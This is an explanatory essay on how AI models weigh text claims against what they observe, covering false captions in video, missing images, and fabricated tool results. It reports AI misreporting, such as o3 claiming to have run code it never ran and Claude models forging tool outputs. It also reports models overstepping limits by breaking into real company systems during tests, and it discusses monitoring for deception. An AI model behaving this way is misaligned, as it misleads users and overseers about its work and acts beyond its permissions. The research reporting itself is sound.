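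It is reasonable to trust a discharge note more than a Reddit post, but the gap between 46.1% and 8.9% may come partly from the claims themselves. The two sets contained different falsehoods, and a popular health myth is more likely to have been refuted in a model's training text than a recommendation the researchers had just invented. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers would have to put the same false claim in both a discharge note and a Reddit post.

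When the experiment varied the argument attached to a claim, saying that many people supported the claim lowered the models' acceptance of it by almost 20 points on average, while saying that a senior clinician had confirmed it raised acceptance. Responding this way is often sensible, but it makes a false endorsement from a doctor more dangerous.

A third study led by Mount Sinai, published in September 2026, tested whether models would follow unsafe instructions. In an example from UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*, the models were told to skip recommended blood tests to save work. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* reports that brief safety reminders lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 open models. Because the study tested obedience, it doesn't show that reminders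 would help a model recognise a false laboratory result.

### What the laboratory system could have settled

Access to the hospital's laboratory system would have exposed some of the inventions. A search for serum neurostatin would find no result for the patient and no test of that name in the catalogue. Another hospital might have done the test, so the missing result would be only weak evidence that it was invented, but the missing catalogue entry would be a good reason to ask about the test.

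The laboratory system would not have helped with other invented details. A sign that a doctor claims to have seen during an examination may leave no record in any instrument. A heart monitor could show that the patient's rhythm is normal, but not whether "cardiac spiral sign" is a real medical term. The recommendation to drink cold milk isn't a measurement, so a model would have to check it against a treatment guideline.

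In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a model reviewed 213 prescriptions with and without the drugs' package inserts. It made unsupported statements, such as wrong doses or invented drug interactions, about 19.7% of the prescriptions without the inserts and 4.7% with them. Eight of the ten remaining errors concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions for more than two drugs. The model produced all these errors itself, so the study doesn't show whether it would have caught a false detail in a prescription. Package inserts are also documents rather than observations of the patient.

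The other study, *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, counted how often an agent called OpenManus invented patient statements or measurement results. The original version averaged 3.4 inventions per case, a version adapted for medicine averaged 2.4, and one with additional tools averaged 2.2. Most of the improvement came before the researchers added those tools.

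Giving a model another source to check also adds a source that could be wrong. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (2026) examines this by showing models an authentic clinical guideline and an altered copy and asking which is more trustworthy. A value the model requests directly from a monitor is harder to falsify than one in a note, as long as the monitor is working and connected to the right patient.

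## A caption contradicts the picture

The models in the smartwatch experiment could barely interpret the motion data, but current vision-language models can usually follow a short clip, so video is a fairer test of whether a model prefers a report to an observation. In *VisualTrust*, an October preprint, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) laid captions over videos and asked eleven models about the scenes. When a caption misstated one fact, the models' average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 51.9%. The paper uses the term "claim deference" for letting text shown in a video override what the video shows.

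A recording is an observation, and a caption someone adds later is a report about it. But both reach the model as pixels in the same frames, so no role label separates them.

### Three versions of each video

The benchmark has 5,063 cases, built from 2,811 videos that range from short clips to hour-long recordings. In one case, a man in a green T-shirt uses tongs to put a large shellfish on a grill, and the question is who moved it. The model receives the video without a caption, with an accurate caption, and with a false caption stating that a red-haired woman in white moved it. The two captions have the same design, position and timing, and differ only in who moved the shellfish.

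Each question has three or four options, including a trap answer that agrees with the misleading caption. Zhu and colleagues chose the correct answer and the trap answer before writing the captions, and checked that no caption covered the evidence. They also reworded or dropped questions that a caption could legitimately answer. For example, "What is the price?" might refer to a price in the caption, so the question would ask for the price on the shelf tag. No question includes an instruction to ignore captions.

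Their main measure counts only answers that were right without a caption:

trap-flip rate = answers that change from correct to the trap / answers that were correct without a caption

| Model | No caption | Accurate caption | Misleading caption | Trap-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 90.9% | 96.8% | 70.9% | 23.4% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 92.5% | 98.0% | 68.1% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.5% | 99.3% | 51.4% | 44.3% |
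| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.1% | 99.4% | 50.9% | 45.6% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 93.4% | 99.2% | 49.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.1% | 98.7% | 47.1% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 78.6% | 97.2% | 38.2% | 52.7% |

On average across all eleven models, accurate captions raised accuracy to 98.5%. Misleading captions changed 42.8% of the correct answers to the trap answer and only 0.6% to another error, so the models were adopting the caption's claim and were not just confused by extra text.

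Seed 2.1 Pro had the highest accuracy without captions, but contradictory captions flipped its answers almost twice as often as Gemini-3.5-Flash's. Model size made little difference to how often answers flipped, at least among the Qwen3.5 models.

Some of the answers that were right without a caption must have been lucky guesses, which a caption could easily change, but only about 4% to 6% of them if the models guessed at random whenever they couldn't see the answer. Random variation between runs is also too small to explain the flips, because when the caption was accurate, at most about 1% of correct answers changed to the trap, whatever kind of fact the question was about.

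The effect of misleading captions varied widely with the kind of fact. The captions flipped 72% of correct answers about whether an event happened or succeeded, and 65% of those about comparisons, such as whether two amounts were equal. The rate was 21% to 22% for words and numbers visible in the scene and 8% for the subject of the whole video. One likely reason is that judging whether an attempt succeeded requires following the action, while a single frame can be enough to read a sign and nearly every frame shows what a video is about.

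Similar research had already found the effect with cruder text. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) printed a wrong answer option on the video frames. On one set of videos, this reduced Gemini-3.1-Pro's accuracy from 74.1% to 58.8% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 42.7% to 7.1%.

In *Caved or Convinced* (2026), the false claim comes from the user rather than a caption. The study separates two reasons a video model may defer to the user. The model sees only a sample of the frames, so it may miss the evidence against the claim. It may also have the evidence and still side with the user, as some of the nine models tested did. In VisualTrust, the model's correct answers without captions show that it usually had enough of the evidence.

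### Captions cited as evidence

Zhu and colleagues also examined the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering, in 300 cases where the answer had flipped to the trap and 300 where it had stayed correct. The models gave the caption as a reason for their answer in 75% to 100% of the flipped cases, depending on the model, and in 4% or 5% of the others.

The models' written reasoning mentioned the contradiction in 138 of the 300 flipped cases, and in 119 of these the model explained it away. For example, Qwen3.5-Plus read 07:05 on a phone's alarm screen, while the caption said the alarm was set for 07:04, and reasoned that the alarm could still be ringing a minute later. Seed 2.1 Pro had identified a support wheel on a bicycle, but after reading a caption that said there wasn't one, it concluded that the wheel was a pedal.

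Gemini-3.5-Flash's written reasoning was different. It read "Sandhill" on a revolving door but answered "Welcome", as the caption said, on the assumption that the question's writer had taken the answer from the caption. Some of the flips may therefore be guesses at the test's answer key, and such guesses would be less common when a real user asks about a real video. The study's categories don't separate these guesses from belief in the caption. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what produced an answer, and a caption could influence a model whose reasoning never mentions it.

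In all three examples, the model correctly attributed the claim to a caption. This fits the results in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026). The researchers gave 11 open models a picture and, as ordinary text, a caption for a different picture, then asked what was in either the image or the caption. The best models, such as Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, almost always reported the right one, but many smaller models mixed them up.

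When Hua and colleagues swapped the markers that label the image and the caption, three of the better models still described the image correctly, but their accuracy on the caption fell to about chance. Image data evidently looks different enough from text for a model to recognise it without a label. A caption inside a video is image data too, like the scene around it, so the model has to recognise the caption from its content.

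### Covering the caption before answering

Asking a model to review its own answer barely helped, perhaps because it had already explained the contradiction away. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a procedure called DEAR that separates checking from answering. It uses the same model in up to three separate roles:

1. A checker watches the video with the question, but without the answer options or any earlier answer, and lists conflicting accounts of the fact in question.
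2. If there is a conflict, a selector judges which account is less credible or relevant and covers it with a black mask, or removes the soundtrack. It has no standing rule to prefer pictures to words.
3. A reader answers from the edited video, without being told what the checker or selector concluded.

If the checker finds no conflict, the reader gets the original video. The table shows the results on 500 videos.

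| Model | Misleading caption, direct answer | Misleading caption, self-review | Misleading caption, DEAR | Accurate caption, DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 49.4% | 54.6% | 85.2% | 98.0% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 47.2% | 50.4% | 82.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 64.0% | 70.0% | 81.8% | 98.2% |

This is a much better outcome than in the smartwatch experiment, where the repair suppressed the wearer's claim and left the models guessing. Here the models answer correctly from the video once the false caption is gone, so they already had usable evidence that the caption was overriding.

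Withholding the checker's report from the reader also helped. Qwen3.5-Plus's accuracy on the masked video was 85.2% without the report and 76.4% with it. The experiment didn't test giving the reader the report with the original video, which would show how much a warning about the conflict helps without masking.

A simpler program could cover every caption. Its accuracy would be about 91% whether the captions were true or false, because that is the average for these three models without captions. DEAR is less accurate than that with false captions and more accurate with true ones, so on these figures it is the better choice if more than about half of captions are true. But it needs two or three calls to the model per question, and it can fail if the caption and the necessary evidence are in the same part of the picture.

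### "Blind faith in text"

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed conference paper, is the best-known earlier account of this behaviour. It describes vision-language models as having "blind faith in text". It tested ten models on questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. Each image came with a passage that supported the correct answer, supported a wrong one, or was irrelevant to the question. A sentence before the passage warned that it might contain errors.

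Deng and colleagues looked at cases where a model gave one answer from the image alone and a different answer from the text alone. They then gave the model both and measured how often it repeated its text-only answer, excluding answers that matched neither. They call this share the text preference ratio. With misleading passages about everyday photographs, the ratio was 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 83% for Claude Haiku, 27% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude Sonnet. "Blind faith" fairly describes the first two models but not Claude Sonnet, whose accuracy didn't fall at all when it was given the misleading passages.

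Telling models to focus on the image had little effect. Putting the text before the image made one model follow the text more often, although the order has no bearing on which is right. Further training on 1,000 examples worked better. It raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with misleading passages from 29% to 71%, but lowered its accuracy with helpful passages from 92% to 88%, so the model had also become slightly too likely to disregard the text.

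Deng and colleagues suggest that the preference for text comes from training, because developers build these models on language models trained on far more text than images. But they also found that models tended to follow whichever source they were more certain about. A model could follow the text because it is biased toward text or because the text is clearer than the image, and a preference ratio can't distinguish the two.

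### A rule for combining text and image

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026), a preprint from October, separates these explanations by making each source less reliable in turn. In one example, a photograph shows a blue sky, a passage describes it as overcast and grey, and the model has to say what colour the sky is. The researchers blurred each image to six degrees and replaced between none and all of the passage's words with random ones, which gave 36 combinations for each of 2,765 examples. As expected, the models moved towards the text when the image was blurred and towards the image when the text was scrambled.

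The rule that Barua and colleagues propose starts from Bayes' rule, with odds that compare the text's answer (grey) with the image's answer (blue). Taking logarithms turns the rule's multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

If the text and the image are independent pieces of evidence, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add up:

*s* = *e*T + *e*V + π0

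- *s* is the model's preference when it has both sources. It is the logarithm of the probability of the text's answer divided by the probability of the image's answer. A positive number favours the text and a negative one the image.
- π0 is the same preference when the model has only the question.
- *e*T is the strength of the text's evidence, measured by giving the model the text alone and subtracting π0 from the resulting preference.
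- *e*V is the strength of the image's evidence, measured in the same way. It is usually negative, because the image supports the other answer.

In this version, each source counts for as much in combination as it does alone. To allow for bias, Barua and colleagues add two weights:

*s* = βT·*e*T + βV·*e*V + π0

βT weights the text and βV weights the image. Each model has one pair of weights for each of the three question sets, while *e*T, *e*V and π0 are measured separately for every example.

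Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the image more weight than the text (1.2 against 0.8), but the text's evidence is stronger (3 against −2), and the model slightly favours the text's answer to begin with (0.2):

0.8 × 3 + 1.2 × (−2) + 0.2 = 0.2

The model gives the text's answer with a probability of about 55%, although it is biased towards the image. The image's extra weight only cancels the text's advantage, so the initial preference of 0.2 tips the result towards the text. If blurring reduces the image's evidence from −2 to −1 and the weights stay the same, the sum becomes 2.4 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, and the probability of the text's answer rises to about 80%.

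One of the real models, Qwen3.5-4B, comes close to this. Its average values for undamaged everyday photographs give 0.426 × 6.13 + 0.756 × (−3.01) − 0.152, or about 0.18.

### How well the rule predicts the answers

Barua and colleagues calculated the weights from cases in which at most one source was damaged, then used them to predict the models' preferences in new examples where both were damaged. The predictions accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in preferences (measured by R²) for three of the four models and 69% for Gemma3-4B.

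The researchers also tested simpler rules. Assuming that a model follows only the source with the stronger effect on its own gave an R² of just 0.45 to 0.61. Counting both sources fully, with no bias, gave 0.48 to 0.72. The original weights, without being recalculated, also predicted preferences almost as well when the researchers blacked out parts of the image and made the passages vaguer. This suggests that the weights describe something stable about each model and are not specific to blurring and scrambled words.

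| Model | Fit (R²) | Text's weight divided by image's weight | Text's evidence divided by image's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.85 | 1.06 to 1.45 | 1.4 to 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.68 | 1.4 to 2.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.69 | 0.96 to 1.27 | 1.4 to 3.8 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.86 | 0.56 to 0.65 | 1.9 to 3.1 |

The last column compares the average strength of the text and image evidence when neither was damaged. The text was stronger for every model on every set of questions, as expected, since the passage states its answer and the image has to be interpreted. Two models still gave the image more weight. Only Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the text more weight throughout, and its 7-billion-parameter version weighted the two about equally.

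### The human experiments behind the rule

Psychologists had a similar debate about sight and touch. *Effects of Haptic Information on the Perception of Dynamic 3-D Movement* describes an experiment by Rock and Victor in which people held an object while looking at it through a lens that distorted its size. They judged the size mostly by sight. This suggested that vision generally dominates touch, but later experiments that made sight less reliable challenged that conclusion. When Heller blurred people's view with stained glass, vision had less influence.

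The usual explanation is that people weight each sense by its reliability. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* gives the formula for the weight on vision:

weight on vision = (1 / variance of sight) / (1 / variance of sight + 1 / variance of touch)

The variance measures how much repeated estimates from one sense scatter. If touch has four times the variance of vision, vision gets a weight of 1 / (1 + ¼), or 0.8, and touch gets the remaining 0.2. An object that looks 50 mm wide and feels 60 mm wide should then seem about 52 mm wide. People come close to this rule in many experiments. *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception* (Allen and Goldreich, 2026) compared the rule with using only the most reliable cue and with taking a plain average, and found that people judging the size of a disk between thumb and finger combined their cues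 optimally.

Barua and colleagues allow for biases because people have them too. They cite research from 2003 in which people located sounds and sights with a systematic bias towards vision, and a 2010 analysis in which listeners differed in how much they relied on sound and sight.

The analogy has limits. The human formula assumes that neither sense is wrong on average and that their errors are unrelated, so a compromise of 52 mm is reasonable. But a caption may be deliberately wrong, and no compromise between "grey" and "blue" would be correct. The formula also gives the ideal weights, whereas Barua and colleagues only measure the actual ones.

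*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) makes the missing comparison, between the weight models give an image and the weight they ideally should. Models estimated a quantity from a picture of a marker on a ruler and a cue in words that disagreed slightly with it. The researchers calculated the ideal weights from each model's errors when it had only one cue. The models gave the image a weight of 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal was 0.15 to 0.54. The two models that were worst at reading the ruler also fell furthest below the ideal, so they discounted the image even more than their errors in reading it justified.

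### Stronger evidence or bias

Models therefore appear to trust text partly because the text is clearer and partly because they are biased toward it, in proportions that vary between models. A high text preference ratio doesn't by itself show that a model trusts text too much.

But Barua and colleagues' rule measures the text's evidence by how far the passage alone moves the model. A model that believes every passage would have a very large *e*T, and the rule would count this as strong evidence, not as bias. How much a passage should move a belief depends on how often such passages are right, as with the plant operator's warnings, and the experiment doesn't measure that. The rule can therefore show that a model treats text and images differently when it combines them, but not that its trust in the text was justified.

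The main test also used only four small open models, although the rule fitted three larger ones with 7 to 12 billion parameters about as well. The test scored the probabilities of two fixed answers instead of letting the models reply freely. When the models reasoned before choosing between the same two answers, 75% to 82% of the choices that didn't depend on the order of the options agreed with the score.

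### When the video settles the answer

The conflicts Barua and colleagues use have no right answer, because either the passage or the photograph could be wrong. VisualTrust's questions are about the recorded scene, so the video determines the correct answers, and an answer that follows a false caption is wrong regardless of why the model gave it.

Following captions could still be reasonable for a model that sees poorly. If a model reads videos correctly 90% of the time and 95% of captions are accurate, the caption is right about 68% of the time when the two disagree. Zhu and colleagues' averages imply that captions make the models more accurate overall as long as at least 82% of the captions are true. Half of the captions in the benchmark are false, but the models had no way to determine that.

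This defence works only if the model is equally unsure about everything it sees. If it reads a clear display correctly 99.9% of the time, a contradicting caption that is 95% reliable should leave it about 98% sure of its own reading. A model should therefore rely on captions for events that are hard to follow and on its own reading when the picture is clear. The eleven models did rely on captions less for words and numbers in the scene than for events, but when given a false caption they still changed about a fifth of the readings they had got right without one.

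## Observations that models report but never made

Besides repeating other people's mistakes, such as false captions, models produce false reports of their own. A fabricated observation is a model's statement that it saw, ran or measured something when it did not. Suppose the plant's assistant writes that it has checked the thermometer and tank 4 is cool, but it never queried the thermometer. This message can be worse than none, because the night shift will probably treat it as a reading and might not check the thermometer themselves.

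### Code that never ran

The best-known case is from April 2025, when the non-profit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. Transluce tested o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, in conversations where the model had no tool for running code. o3 often claimed to have run code anyway. It told one user that it had generated and tested a large prime number in Python, and when the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying error. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a laptop.

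Transluce's researchers found the first cases by talking to o3 themselves. They then had a second language model hold many more conversations with o3 and searched the transcripts for similar claims. The claims were easy to check because a model without a code tool can't have run any code.

Transluce offered several explanations. Training may reward a model for correct answers but not for stating what it can't do. A model trained with tools may also respond as if it still had them. And o3 lost its earlier reasoning when a new message arrived, so it had no record of that reasoning when a user asked how it had reached an answer.

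Halstead and Westover give a more precise version of the first explanation. Suppose a user asks for an answer by a particular method, and the program that scores replies during training can't check whether the model used it because it sees only the reply. Other things being equal, a reply claiming to have used the method then scores higher than one admitting it didn't. The false claim raises the score only if the answer looks like what the method would have produced. Consistent with this, o3-mini lied more often about its reasoning on a factorisation task when a comment said that the number was prime. A simpler possibility is imitation. People who answer programming questions often write that they ran the code, usually truthfully, and a model that has learned to write like them may add the same sentence.

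OpenAI confirmed in the GPT-5 system card (August 2025), which describes the model's safety tests, that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions. To reduce this in gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI gave the model tasks it couldn't complete and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't. The table shows how often each model's reply misrepresented its actions or reasoning, which OpenAI calls deception.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
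|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts, with the charts removed | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing tasks with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model can't overcome | 47% | 17% |

This is a large improvement, but the training tasks included missing images, broken tools and impossible coding problems, so the tests don't show how well the honesty carries over to other situations.

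OpenAI also used a program to monitor the models' written reasoning in conversations representative of real use. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's as deceptive. These percentages include behaviour other than fabricated observations, such as leaving out required citations. On a test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, but that share would be lower in ordinary conversations if deception is rarer there.

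### What the 2026 system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a similar check before release. OpenAI took conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model write its own version of the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It concluded that the release was unlikely to increase misbehaviour very significantly, which is a much weaker claim than saying fabrication has stopped.

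Anthropic tests for invented inputs more directly. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, some prompts request a tool the model doesn't have. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing anything on 26.0% of these prompts and Mythos Preview on 84.8%. When the prompt referred to a missing attachment or other absent content, Mythos Preview scored 93.8%. Earlier Claude models often wrote out a complete tool call and its result, as if the result had come from a real database.

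A model that scores better on such tests may still skip checks in ordinary work. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of how a later model, Claude Mythos 5, behaved in 886 sessions of real use inside the company. Recurring problems included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

Researchers can test whether a model reports observations it never made by asking about an image without supplying it, since any visual detail in the answer must be invented. For *Mirage*, a preprint from March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 such questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

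On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions without mentioning that the image was missing or expressing any doubt. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342". When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with anatomical detail that fit the tissue it named. Someone who believed they had uploaded a slide would have no reason to suspect either answer.

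This seems to conflict with gpt-5-thinking's 9% in OpenAI's missing-chart test, but the tests use different questions and measures. OpenAI counted replies classified as deceptive, while Asadi and colleagues counted every reply in which GPT-5, acting as judge, found no admission or doubt. Their measure would include replies that answered in general terms without describing a picture. It's also possible that training on missing images works best for questions like those in the training set.

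The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often models noticed that an image was missing. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models failed to notice the missing image 90% to 100% of the time. A line stating that the message had one attachment also raised the failure rate. The models relied on this report when they could have checked the input itself. They noticed missing images more often in the companies' own chat applications, but the same line largely removed that advantage.

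Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any images. In the study's most alarming result, the model reported diseases more often overall than it reported normal findings or refused to answer. The invented diagnoses included heart attacks and melanomas. But every prompt stated that an image was attached, so the experiment shows what happens when an upload fails but the software records it as successful. It doesn't show how often the model invents a disease when the prompt doesn't say an image is attached.

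*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation for both the invention and the bias. Training data almost always pair a question with a suitable image, so a model never learns what to do without one. When the image is missing, the model answers as if it had seen the one that its training data make most likely for that question. For medical questions, that image shows a disease, because people tend to publish medical images that show something noteworthy.

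Ordinary software can handle the simplest cases, without a better model, by counting the attachments and stopping if there are none. Blank or irrelevant images are harder to catch. In *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026), 14 models gave unsupported answers 57.3% to 75.0% of the time in a test with 19,004 samples. A separate program that compares the image with the question, and withholds the answer if they don't match, reduced the rate to 7.5%. The program sorted images into related, unrelated and blank with 83.5% accuracy, so it could also block some legitimate answers.

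### Benchmarks that don't require seeing

Developers use sets of questions about images to show how well their models see. If a model can answer the questions without the images, its score partly measures something else. Asadi and colleagues define a mirage score to measure this:

mirage score = accuracy without the images / accuracy with the images

Across four models and six benchmarks, the average was 70% to 80%. The table shows results for three of the models on three of the benchmarks. The percentages without images are calculated from the number of questions each model answered correctly, and the last column shows accuracy on a reduced set of questions.

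| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, reduced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 44% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 45% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 44% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 38% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
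| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 48% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 45% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

The mirage score somewhat overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. MicroVQA has five answer options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5.1's mirage score on it is 44 / 61.5, or about 71%, but subtracting 20 points from both figures lowers it to about 57%. The paper also claims that every model's score without images was higher than the gain from adding them. The counts in the table contradict this for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, where the images added 37 and 40 points.

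Still, all nine scores without images are well above chance, so the questions must contain usable clues, or the models must have been trained on some of them. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, again without images, it did better than the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had not practised on 100,000 questions with the same hidden patterns, so the comparison is weak evidence about medical skill.

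To make the test fairer, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 23% to 26% of each benchmark. Some of the removed questions had been answered by lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently and at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³).

The procedure also makes the remaining scores hard to interpret. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero, because only questions it had got wrong are left. This may be why GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below chance. Asadi and colleagues therefore use the reduced sets only to compare the three models. Even then, both changes in ranking involve second and third place, where the new scores differ by at most 2 points.

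To find questions that can be answered without an image, benchmark designers already tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower with this instruction than when they left out the image without saying so, which means this screening misses some of those questions. They suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image uses clues it doesn't use when guessing. The comparison can't establish this, because the instruction to guess also asked the model to explain its choice, and that request could itself have affected the answers.

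Models do sometimes use images. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, having the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, depending on the subject. A single score over many subjects does not show this variation.

### Failing to check and failing to update

A model can also make an unsupported claim when a single tool call could supply the missing evidence. It may fail to check, or it may check and then fail to change its answer. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, measures these failures separately. "Occurrence" is how often a model makes an unsupported claim without prompting, and "conditional repair" is how often it withdraws such a claim after receiving the missing evidence.

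Each task shows a table of five candidates and asks whether exactly one qualifies. One field that could change the answer is marked as not supplied. The prompt defines a missing value as unknown, not false, forbids assumptions, and offers one tool call that would return the value. Qwen3-32B still named a candidate without the necessary evidence in 33 of 512 responses. In one case, it wrote that the missing field could make a second candidate qualify, then excluded that candidate because the field didn't contain a yes.

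Bronder returned to the exact point at which each of the 33 claims had occurred and continued the conversation in three ways. The tool's replies differed by only one character, a code whose meaning the prompt explained:

- When the reply contradicted the claim, the model withdrew it in all 33 cases.
- When the reply supported the claim, the model kept it in all 33 cases.
- When the reply contained no information, the model withdrew none of the claims.

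On these tasks, Qwen3-32B went wrong only because it failed to check. Giving it another turn without new evidence made no difference, much as asking video models to review their answers barely helped against false captions. But the evidence here was decisive and easy to read, and Bronder tested only whether the model would withdraw a positive claim, not whether it would adopt a new one. The video models often failed to update even when they had the contradicting evidence.

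The other model, Gemma 4 31B, used the tool in all 512 responses. It produced no unsupported claims to repair, so its repair rate is undefined rather than zero. It may have used the tool because it detected that evidence was missing, or it may call any tool it is offered. Tasks with complete tables would have distinguished these explanations, but Bronder didn't give it any.

The failures were also erratic. Bronder ran each of 256 prompts twice. Of the 31 that produced an unsupported claim, 29 did so in only one run. A single successful test is therefore weak evidence that a model will check next time.

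### A rule that checks for the model

In a separate experiment, Bronder added a program that makes the check when Qwen3-32B doesn't. After the model gives a final answer, the program tries every permitted value in the missing field, which it can do without being given the correct answer. If different values would lead to different correct answers and the model has still named a candidate, the program requests the real value and gives the model another turn.

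In 64 cases where the missing value mattered, the model made 21 unsupported claims, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. The rule added 21 tool calls, after which the model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones. The number of correct answers rose from 54 to 64, and the number of answers with adequate evidence rose from 43 to 64. The number with adequate evidence is the better measure of the problem, because accuracy counts the 11 lucky answers as successes.

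The rate of unsupported claims was 33% in this experiment and 6% in the 512 responses, so neither is a good estimate for other tasks. The rule also works only if a program can identify the missing field and list its possible values. A plant could do this for tank temperatures, but few everyday questions have a labelled missing field. It is also unknown how many unnecessary checks the rule would trigger in normal use. In 30 of 32 control cases with complete information, Bronder deliberately supplied redundant evidence to see whether it would change a correct answer, and it never did.

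### What a log can prove

Most of these tests compare a model's account with what researchers independently know about its tools and inputs. In the tool experiments, they have a log or know that the model had no tool, and in the image experiments, they know that they sent no image.

A log is only useful for checking whether a model made the observation it reports if the software that runs the tools writes the log. A transcript that saves whatever the model outputs would include the forged database results that earlier Claude models produced. If the log is complete and contains no query to the thermometer, the assistant's claim to have checked tank 4 is false. The tank may still be cool, just as 11 of the 21 unsupported answers in Bronder's test happened to be right.

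A query in the log shows that the software requested a reading and received 96.4 °C, and anyone can compare that number with the assistant's message. It doesn't show that the thermometer was accurate or that the reading influenced the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Thinking used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, and it now monitors for this behaviour. A log that only counted tool calls would not distinguish this from ordinary tool use.

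For images, the log shows only that a file arrived. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that an answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so the study compares answers given with and without it. If a description stays the same when the image is removed, it provides no evidence about the image.

An unchanged answer is less conclusive than an unchanged description, because the model may have read the X-ray correctly and the question may also have been easy to guess. Replacing the X-ray with one that shows the opposite finding would be more informative, since a model that uses the image should then change its answer. One comparison is not enough, because a model's answers can vary from run to run.

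Some claims can't be checked against any outside record. If a model says that it tried every possible factor before calling a number prime, the only record of that work is the model's own written reasoning. OpenAI's monitor depends on that reasoning being reasonably faithful. It is safer to have a program factorise the number and check the result.

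## Real events taken for unreal ones: denied news and misdescribed test environments

Besides inventing observations, language models sometimes treat real events as unreal. In January 2026, two chatbots denied that the United States had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, hours after it happened. That year, Anthropic's models also broke into the systems of real companies during security tests, in some cases after concluding that the internet they had reached was simulated.

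### The Maduro denials

The raid took place on 3 January. Within hours, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked several chatbots about it. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, quotes two of the answers in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, rejected the premise of the question and added that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". According to Marcus, Claude and Google's chatbot did not get the news wrong, but neither his article nor *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) quotes their answers.

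The chatbots that denied the news had live search. CJR points out that every major chatbot company advertises a way to look up current information. But searching costs money and takes time, so software first determines whether a question needs it, and the companies don't disclose how.

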